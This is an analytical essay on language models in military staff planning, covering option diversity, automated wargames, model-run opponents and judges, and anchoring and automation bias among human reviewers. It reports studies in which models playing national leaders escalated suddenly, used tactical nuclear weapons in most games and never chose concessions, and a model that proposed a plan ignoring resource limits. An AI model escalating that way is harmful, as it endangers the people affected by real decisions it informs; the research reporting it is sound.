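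Some anecdotal evidence suggests that the options can offer real variety. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He thought such software was useful for suggesting what an air planner would overlook. A tool can therefore give a specialized crew new options even if most of its list is repetitive.

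Research on other kinds of writing suggests that language models will produce repetitive options. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of the sets of 50 answers, the average similarity was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

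Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study includes answers from people, who might also choose the river.

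The criticism of the measurement is convincing, but the concern for planners remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% still used the river. If courses of action repeat at a similar rate, a staff that runs one prompt ten times may get the same airlift eight times. Buying models from several companies might not help much.

Instructions to avoid the obvious answer may help somewhat. They cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have been in the wording. Asking for several options in one answer, instead of repeating a request for one, may help a staff more. Some models answered with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the sample appeared only in such lists, though the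 lists came mostly from five models.

No published study appears to have measured this kind of variety in courses of action written by language models. Results for metaphors may not apply to military plans, because a plan has to fit the terrain and the available forces, and sometimes only one or two approaches can work, as in the Swedish simulations of a peninsula's defense.

Text similarity would also be a poor test for plans. COA A and COA B share the port, the residents, the ship and the deadline, so their texts would look alike even though the operations are different. Conversely, "air bridge" and "helicopter shuttle" could describe the same flights. A better method would have planners sort the options by their main idea, without knowing who or what wrote them, and discard any that fail screening. Schaeffer and colleagues' measure of variety could then be applied to the groups. If *pᵢ*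 is the share of options in group *i*, the effective number of options is

*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

If ten options each use a different idea, *N* = 10. If eight are airlifts, one uses boats and one uses the road, *N* is about 1.9, which is roughly the variety of two equally common ideas. Calculating *N* for a human staff's options too would show whether the software had given the commander more variety.

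## Testing the options in wargames run by language models

A valid option can still fail once an opponent reacts to it, and staffs use wargames to find such failures. When the officers wargamed COA A for the port, they added a fallback through the harbor and estimated roughly when the commander would have to switch to it. Those additions are more useful to the staff than knowing whether COA A won or lost.

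Staffs have time for only a few wargames. In Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, Bob Chalmers, the technical lead of a project there, imagines an AI testing a commander's plans "over thousands of variations instead of a few." The value of those games would depend on who plays the enemy and who decides what each move achieves.

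### A turn in an automated wargame

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an early system whose code and main prompts are public. It has three kinds of agent. A player states what one side does. A team gathers answers from several players, and its leader merges them into one. The control agent moderates by asking for moves and deciding their outcomes. A person can take over the role of any player or the moderator through a web page.

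To test COA A this way, the staff would write the opening situation and a short persona for each player, such as "Your goal is to take the port before the foreigners leave" for the armed group. The software would then send each player the record of the game so far, its persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Neither player would see the other's answer. The task force might start its flights and guard the sports field, while the armed group sends a mortar team toward the hill.

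The control agent receives both answers and an instruction to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next period, which the staff could set at two hours. Hogan and Brennen add "Include unexpected consequences" to this prompt. The control agent might write that the helicopters completed two trips before mortar fire began and that a crowd of townspeople blocked the road to the field. The software adds the moves and the result to a history, labeling each entry with the name of the agent that wrote it. The next turn starts from that history, and after the game the staff can question a chatbot about it.

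No player ordered the crowd into the road. Such events make the game more realistic, but the control agent can also invent orders that no player gave, which Hogan and Brennen list among its most common faults. An officer would have to compare each result with the players' moves to tell such events from invented orders.

The mortar team's arrival time is a bigger problem. Nothing in this loop calculates whether the team needs two hours or five, so the control agent picks whatever makes a plausible story. Hogan and Brennen exclude games that depend on exact positions on a complicated map, as the port evacuation does. Their main example was a political crisis between two invented countries over a disputed province. They gave each leader either a "dove" persona, which put avoiding war first, or a "hawk" persona, which put national aims first, and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict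 broke out in one run with two doves, four with one of each and 14 with two hawks.

The models evidently followed their roles. But the hawks had instructions to pursue their aims even if this meant war, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a real war would be. Hogan and Brennen also warn against putting much trust in the raw frequencies.

### Games judged in words and games judged by simulation

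Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) describes two systems built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, one that works in words and another that relies on a physics-based simulation. In the first, SAGE, language models replace some or all of the human participants. They can play advisers, enemy leaders or the arbiter who decides the outcome, much as in Snow Globe.

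GenWar uses a language model mainly as a translator. The user describes a plan in plain English, and the model turns it into inputs for a military simulation called AFSIM. AFSIM then calculates what happens, whether the players are people or models. Specialists can need a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario by hand, while GenWar takes minutes.

AFSIM rejects physically impossible inputs. Andrew Mara, who heads the laboratory's national security analysis, gave the example of landing 16 aircraft on the moon. But AFSIM can't detect a mistake that is physically possible. If the user asks for a company on the hill above the sports field and the model enters the coordinates of the next hill, AFSIM will run the simulation with the company on the wrong hill.

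A physics simulation also can't determine whether frightened residents will leave their homes and walk to the field. SAGE can answer that question, but no calculation supports its answer. James Miller, an assistant director of the laboratory, admitted that when models fill every role the game "loves to go off the rails." Mara thinks such games are useful for finding patterns and odd outcomes that people should then think through. That is a sensible use of SAGE, and more modest than having it choose between COA A and COA B.

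Models can also analyze a simulation's results. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) ran five versions of a simulated battle ten times each at a Chinese state-owned electronics company and had models write reports on the data. Models that worked in steps and used tools for calculations and charts did better than models that wrote the whole report in one go. For reports covering several runs of one version, human evaluators gave the largest model 7.8 out of 10 with the steps and tools and 6.0 without. Layout made up a fifth of the score and accuracy less than a third, so a well-laid-out report with some wrong numbers could still score well.

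### Wargaming tools for staffs

The US Air Force's WarMatrix follows the simulation approach. The service first used it in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026, according to its article *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. More than 150 participants played six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. People kept control of planning and judging, simulations informed their rulings, and the system recorded decisions and the evidence for them. A staff can use such a record to trace a surprising loss to one assumption, which is hard to do with a story that a model wrote.

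The U.S. Air Force's slide deck *WarMatrix* says the system cuts the time needed to develop wargames and operation plans by 70% to 80%, but doesn't explain how the comparison was made. The slides put a traditional wargame at 12 to 18 months. If that is the baseline, even an 80% cut leaves more than two months, so the figure has little bearing on a 72-hour evacuation. The slides' roadmap lists AI-generated courses of action and games against an AI opponent as development work.

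The Air Force has asked industry for AI agents that imitate an adversary in simulations running up to 10,000 times faster than real time (DefenseScoop, 2025). At that speed, the whole port evacuation would take 26 seconds. On 30 November 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the service would use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both the friendly and the enemy side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that he also suggested building personas of commanders. Niewood acknowledged that "adversaries may think differently than we do." Using one tool for both sides makes that difference harder to simulate, because the simulated enemy may end up planning like an American staff with different equipment.

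Army students have tested courses of action with a model's help. At the Command and General Staff College, 32 students in two staff groups played nine full turns in a day with an AI agent that fellow students had built. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* calls this a fivefold increase. With more turns, a staff can follow a plan past its opening moves and see, for instance, whether the boats can take over from the helicopters. But the number of turns doesn't show whether the students found more weaknesses.

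Captain Regina Ebell, one of the agent's creators, said the team had to learn to focus the model through increasingly precise prompts. This is good practice for most tasks, but in a wargame, a staff that keeps refining the prompt until the result looks reasonable may stop when its favorite plan wins.

A wargame can expose flaws in a language model's plan, as one did at the Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes the game, in which one team could consult Donovan, a Scale AI product then running GPT-4o. Donovan proposed a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players noticed about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost because of the delay.

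This is an anecdote about one team and a model that is now old. But the game exposed the flaw because Donovan only advised the players. If the same model had also determined what their forces could do, the missing resources might have gone unnoticed.

### How models behave as opponents

A language model is an attractive opponent because it is always available and can play as often as the staff wants. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), written by a practitioner, says that models can now play a "decent (not perfect)" enemy. Most published research, however, has put models in charge of countries.

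Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models lead invented nations and choose from 27 types of action. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they distinguished little between players with different backgrounds.

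*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. They chose from 30 verbal descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

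Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of actions.

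Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The game may also have discouraged concessions, since every match produced a winner. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own nuclear crisis with AI players and argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. A staff can't correct well for an aggressive opponent without knowing whether the model, the prompt or the rules make it aggressive.

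Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have measured such tendencies with separate questions instead of games. Their first benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying which countries filled the roles. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

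The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear policy in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use in under 2% of answers.

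Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising the leader of North Korea and 10% when advising the leader of the United States. The first benchmark had found models more willing to recommend escalation when advising the United States than when advising China or Russia. The two tests used different models and questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but a tendency found in one test may not appear in the next. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the figures to rank models for nuclear advice.

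Models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so it is unclear how much people's answers to the same questions would vary.

These studies concern decisions that heads of state make. A task force commander at the port has a mission, a deadline and an order not to cross the border, and can't decide to threaten a nuclear strike. The rates of nuclear use are therefore almost no help in judging a staff's plan. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

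A general reluctance to back down could still affect a staff's wargame. In COA B, a real armed group might turn back when it finds a battalion at the bridge. An opponent that never retreats would attack, so the game would exaggerate the soldiers' losses and make COA A look better by comparison. No published study appears to have tested whether models behave this way when they play the enemy. Inconsistency seems more likely to carry over to a staff's wargame, because the random choice of words affects a model's answers at every level of command.

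### How consistent the judge is

The judge may matter more than either player, since it decides what every move achieves. War Room (2026) reports that Army War College seminars have already used language models to speed up judging. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much the outcomes depend on how a model judges.

Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games about AI agents that broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Players had stated each action's odds of success. The judge turned these odds into a target number, which the roll of a 20-sided die, plus any bonus, had to reach. Epstein kept the actions and rolls and changed only the judging. For one action with a claimed 60% chance of success, the rulebook gave a target of 9, so a roll of 10 with a bonus of 2 succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target freely, it gave a target of 12 and no bonus, so the same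 roll failed.

When Epstein reran the models, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed if the models set targets freely, and 3% to 6% changed if they started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it. If a comparison of COA A and COA B depends on four rulings, and each independently has a 15% chance of changing in a second game, there is a 48% chance that at least one will change. If each ruling has a 5% chance of changing, that falls to 19%.

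A stable overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the reversals mostly canceled out, and the number of successful actions rose by only eight. Which actions succeed matters more to a staff than how many do. Suppose one panel rules that the mortar team reaches the hill and that an enemy patrol elsewhere is stopped, while another panel rules the opposite on both. The two panels have the same success rate, but the airlift ends only under the first.

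The models gave little warning that a ruling was doubtful. They could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings on the panel. The panel also reversed the rulebook's outcomes about as often when its members largely agreed as when they disagreed widely. The number of rulings behind a conclusion was a better guide to its reliability. One of the exercise's four findings depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed in the repeat runs of every judge tested. Another depended on 190 and changed in only one repeat run.

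Epstein's players followed scripts, and the subject wasn't military. The test also had no correct answers, so it measured consistency but not accuracy, and a rulebook can produce the same wrong result every time. Still, a staff should probably set fixed values for what it can calculate, such as the mortar team's walking speed, and leave the model to judge only the rest.

### One model as planner, enemy and judge

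The weakest arrangement has a single model write the plan, play the opponent and judge the result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that in such games a model's words determine both what a side attempts and what then happens. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that the game is safe. That would rule out even a quick brainstorming session, which seems too strict when a staff checks the results by other means, but the argument is much stronger when a staff treats the game as proof that a plan works.

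Suppose a model drafts COA A without accounting for the hill above the sports field. When it plays the armed group, it sends everyone down the road, where the company at the field can stop them. As the judge, it rules that the airlift succeeds. The staff could run the game a thousand times and see the airlift succeed every time, because the same omission affects the plan, the enemy's moves and the verdict.

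A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Let *f* be the share of plans with a serious flaw, *m* the share of flawed plans that pass the wargame anyway, and *s* the share of sound plans that pass. The chance that a plan is flawed even though it passed is

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)*s*)

Suppose 30% of plans are flawed and 90% of sound plans pass the wargame. The table shows how the results change as the game misses more of the flawed plans.

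| Flawed plans that pass the wargame | Chance that a plan is flawed after passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 30% |

In the last row, flawed plans pass as often as sound ones, so a plan that passes still has a 30% chance of being flawed, the same as before the game. Repeating the game helps only if a new run can reveal flaws that the last one didn't. The percentages are invented, and no public test appears to have measured how many flawed plans a language model passes when it judges its own work.

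A staff can weaken this link by using different models, though how much a second model adds depends on the question. The nuclear benchmark gives some support for this. Of the 28 possible pairs among its eight models, 27 differed significantly in their choices about escalation, but none differed on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because all the models almost always advised against it.

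Models that make different choices can still overlook the same fact. In Epstein's test, the share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when Gemini replaced Claude Opus 5 as the judge than when Claude Opus 5 judged again. Models from different companies tend to produce similar ideas in open-ended writing. A second model costs little and is worth trying, but the staff should give its agreement less weight than an independent second opinion.

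Human opponents can bring in ideas that no model produced. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model able to mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how odd people are. A person playing the armed group might send fighters into the crowd of residents, or wait for the helicopters to run low on fuel.

But people share blind spots too. In another War College exercise, on 1 July 2025, students wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Wilcox and Metcalf report that neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention, and that the human facilitator pointed out the omission. They conclude that such models are by design incapable of the reasoning an unprecedented problem requires, but one exercise is far too little evidence for that. The episode does suggest that the most useful human critic is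 someone who hasn't worked on the plan. An intelligence officer who plays the enemy using the staff's own brief may repeat its mistakes.

A simulation is independent of the model in another way, because it calculates times and losses from numbers. In the IFPV study, these calculations exposed a weakness that a language model had underrated. For the port, however, a simulator would reveal the threat from the mortar team only if someone had entered the hill as a possible destination. If the model that wrote COA A also chooses the enemy's routes, the simulator will calculate how long the armed group takes to come down the road but will still leave out the hill.

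## Reviewing a machine's draft and comparing staff-built options

An automated wargame can miss the same things as the plan it tests, so staffs still depend on officers to find a plan's faults. How well officers do this may depend on where the plan came from. Even if the same plan reaches the commander, officers who built rival options have compared them with each other, while officers who received a language model's finished draft have looked for faults in a single text.

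### One airlift, checked in two ways

Suppose that 40 of the 600 residents at the port are hospital patients on stretchers, and that each stretcher takes up four seats. The patients need 160 seats, which fills all eight helicopters for one trip. The other 560 residents need three and a half trips, so the airlift takes five trips instead of four.

In one headquarters, one officer builds COA A and a second builds COA B. The second officer has to get the residents to the harbor, so he or she calls the hospital about trucks and learns about the stretchers. When the two officers compare COAs, the second asks how the helicopters will carry the patients, and the staff corrects A. If the commander asks why nobody is using the beach north of the port, the second officer can explain that the surf is too high for the boats.

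In another headquarters, a language model writes COA A as a complete order and the staff reviews it. According to the order, 600 people need four trips. The arithmetic is right for seated passengers, and every sentence agrees with the planning documents, which don't mention the hospital. An officer who checks the text for mistakes finds none. If the commander asks about the beach, the staff can ask the model, which will probably give a sensible answer. But unless the model's earlier output mentioned the beach, this answer is a new argument, and the staff has no evidence that the model ever considered landing there.

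Commanders have always reviewed plans that other people wrote, so the change affects the staff more than the commander. However, a commander can question someone who worked through the problem when the staff built the plan, and there may be no such person when a machine drafted it. The table lists four differences between the two headquarters.

| | Comparing two staff-built options | Reviewing one machine draft |
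|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Work on B reveals the patients that A left out | The draft contains no sentence about patients to correct |
| Starting point | Each officer begins with the situation | Every officer begins with the airlift |
| Knowledge | Officers know about the hospital, the surf and the loading times | Officers know what the draft and the packet contain |
| Disagreement | Two officers defend different plans | One text presents one plan |

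This example makes the human staff look good by design. Experiments give a more mixed picture, and few of them involve military plans.

### Finding what a draft leaves out

In the closest experiment, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft around bad weather with the help of a computer. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and request the shortest route that met them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start. Every pilot had access to the same weather data and could draw other routes.

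In the first of four cases, all 30 pilots chose to pass north of a line of thunderstorms. The computer's route turned close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots who could request a route took it, as did nine of the ten who saw a suggestion automatically. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that path, while six stayed farther north.

Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to how the pilots worked. Drawing a route one leg at a time made pilots zoom in on the point where they had to turn. There they saw how close the storm was and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and decided it was fine. The computer treated the forecast as certain, and the suggested route did not show that this was an assumption.

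The stretchers in the port example are a similar problem. In both cases, the proposal lacks something that people discover by working through the details, and a finished proposal lets them skip that work. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes also worked out more than one in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues considered both northern paths reasonable, though, so the omission did no harm here.

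Pilots who drew their own routes also missed things. In the second case, four of these ten pilots went south of a storm, into headwinds that added about 3% to fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three pilots in the group of ten never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. A machine's draft can therefore include things that people forget, and also leave out things they would have noticed.

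MA-Bench showed that language models often leave things out of a mission analysis, but no published study appears to have measured how many of these gaps a reviewing officer would catch. The flight-planning results suggest that an officer would catch more of them by redoing part of the work than by reading the draft carefully.

### Anchoring on the first proposal

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to stay close to the first figure or idea they see. Layton and colleagues designed their third case to test what would happen when the computer's suggestion was poor. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with scattered storms along the way. Because the computer treated the forecast as certain, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge.

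One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern path, as did three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically. The groups are small, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these numbers. Five pilots in the first and third groups chose the eastern path. If the computer had no influence on them, chance alone would split those five between the two groups at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

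The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One later said he would have preferred the western route.

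These pilots generated alternatives to the suggestion but judged them more strictly than the route they already had, and Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. Officers reviewing the port draft could do the same. They might reject the boats because nobody has checked the harbor for mines, then go back to the airlift without asking who could reach the hill above the sports field.

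*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) later combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers who did the same experiment. It concluded that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. This matters for planning because a staff's reading of the situation determines which options it thinks of.

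A more recent experiment, described in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), measured anchoring on numbers. Participants saw an anchor either before or after the background information, then estimated a quantity. The researchers used an index in which 0 means that the estimate equals the anchor and 1 means that it is as far from the anchor as the true value is. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came afterward. Suppose a draft allows two hours to bring the residents to the sports field, and the true figure is six. At those averages, an officer would still underestimate the time, giving about 4.0 hours after seeing the draft first or about 4.7 after reading the background first.

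Experts also anchor on a machine's suggestion, even after making their own judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and then another with an AI recommendation. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the experts' earlier judgment had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's advice 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved toward the AI's figure whether this made their estimate better or worse.

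The best evidence against assuming that people should always work alone first comes from a medical trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference materials, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

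The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians did with its help, so clinicians who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a good one. In the pilots' third case, by contrast, the researchers knew the suggestion was poor. Whether seeing a draft first harms a staff depends largely on how good the draft is, which the staff doesn't know when it starts reading.

Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' initial diagnoses could anchor the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A staff that pastes COA A into the prompt and asks for an independent view may likewise get COA A back and mistake this for confirmation. The 3% figure also suggests that clinicians who had seen the AI's list seldom copied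 all of it.

Starting with a human judgment is also risky, because that judgment can be wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before seeing a model's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or strengthen a mistaken first impression.

### What people learn by doing the work

A staff that builds a plan also learns about the situation, and it may need that knowledge when the plan fails. If mortar fire closes the sports field, an officer who worked out COA B already knows how many people fit in a boat and how long loading takes. An officer who only reviewed COA A has to look up those figures or ask the model.

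Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested something similar with 393 people recruited online. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Working from seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, they had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

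Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented material. Afterward, participants summarized as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
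| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes, those with the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end. When they had 30 minutes, those who began alone did better. This reversal is statistically significant, although the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes are not. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered significantly less than those who never had it.

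Extra time added few new arguments to the essays of people who started with the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not supplied. Going from 10 to 30 minutes added about two such arguments for people who began alone, but only 0.28 for those with early access and 0.07 for those with constant access. Officers given more time to review a machine's draft may likewise spend it on the ideas already there, so a headquarters may gain less from the extra time than it expects. Participants also rated their own critical thinking similarly whichever access they had, so reviewers may not notice what they are missing.

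The comparison with military staffs is loose. An essay is much simpler than an operation plan, and half an hour is much shorter than 72 hours. Zhi and colleagues also didn't test whether the people who remembered more could adapt better when circumstances changed, as a staff would need to at the port. Even the best group remembered only about three of the seven documents, and the DASH crews also often forgot what they had read. Officers learn by building a plan, but they still need written records.

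The 10-minute results support using a machine's draft in an emergency. If the task force had two hours instead of 72 to begin the evacuation, a staff that started from a model's draft might well produce a better plan than a staff that started from nothing.

Reviewing drafts could also weaken officers' skills over time. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgment by exercising it, and that repeatedly deferring to a machine gradually weakens it. This seems plausible, since officers who have never built an airlift plan may not know what such plans usually leave out. But an experiment lasting less than an hour can't show whether this happens over a career.

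### Disagreement among authors

When two officers build different plans, each has a reason to look for faults in the other's. The officer who wrote COA B asks what happens if a mortar team reaches the hill, and the one who wrote COA A asks why the first resident has to wait eighteen hours. A machine's single draft has no rival author, so the reviewers have to think of these questions themselves.

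This difference has the least direct evidence. The airline pilots and the participants in Zhi and colleagues' experiment worked alone, so neither experiment measured what a colleague's objections would add. Everett and colleagues' trial gives indirect support. Their system placed the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses side by side, marked where they disagreed and criticized each one. An earlier trial with the same cases but an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement over reference materials alone. Everett and colleagues attribute the different results to their system's collaborative design. They may be right, but the two trials had different participants, and neither was designed to isolate the effect of showing disagreements.

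A language model can supply some opposing arguments if people consult it late enough. Among Zhi and colleagues' participants who had 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot wrote the most one-sided essays, with an average of 4.41 more arguments for one side than for the other. For those who got the chatbot in the last third of the time, the gap was 3.42, with about the same total number of arguments. Eight of them first argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two arguments in its favor, all of which the chatbot had also given.

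A staff can become just as attached to its own plan, and a model that lists the case for the boats may help. But the model has no stake in COA B and won't keep arguing for it after the staff dismisses the point. Its answers may also shift toward whatever plan the staff puts in the prompt, as the medical AI's did.

### Cadets and soldiers who received machine advice

Many writers on military AI fear automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Two recent experiments with military participants found less of it than this literature would suggest. One found the opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a machine's advice more than they should.

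Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice, some of it wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer.

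In the easier rounds, participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are based on all trials in those rounds, including ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

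The adjustment matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their better judgment of the advice, but the study can't establish this. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's military.

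Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates participants' distrust of the AI. The researchers say they analyzed trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But members of the public should have received AI advice of any kind in only about 1,560 easy rounds, and the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore seems to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was right and the advice agreed with it.

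The study of Israeli personnel is larger and uses a more realistic system. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a replica of an AI targeting system the military uses and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

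Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. But other work also suggests that people don't always rely on a machine. The Australian Army Research Centre found that participants in simulations of decisions about lethal force may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data. By contrast, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. Because these results differ so much, a rate from one task is a poor guide to another.

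Reviewing a plan is probably harder than either military task. A cadet who identifies an aircraft answers one question and has the evidence in the picture. A draft for the port contains hundreds of statements, and its worst fault may be something it leaves out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which an officer who opens a finished draft usually has not done.

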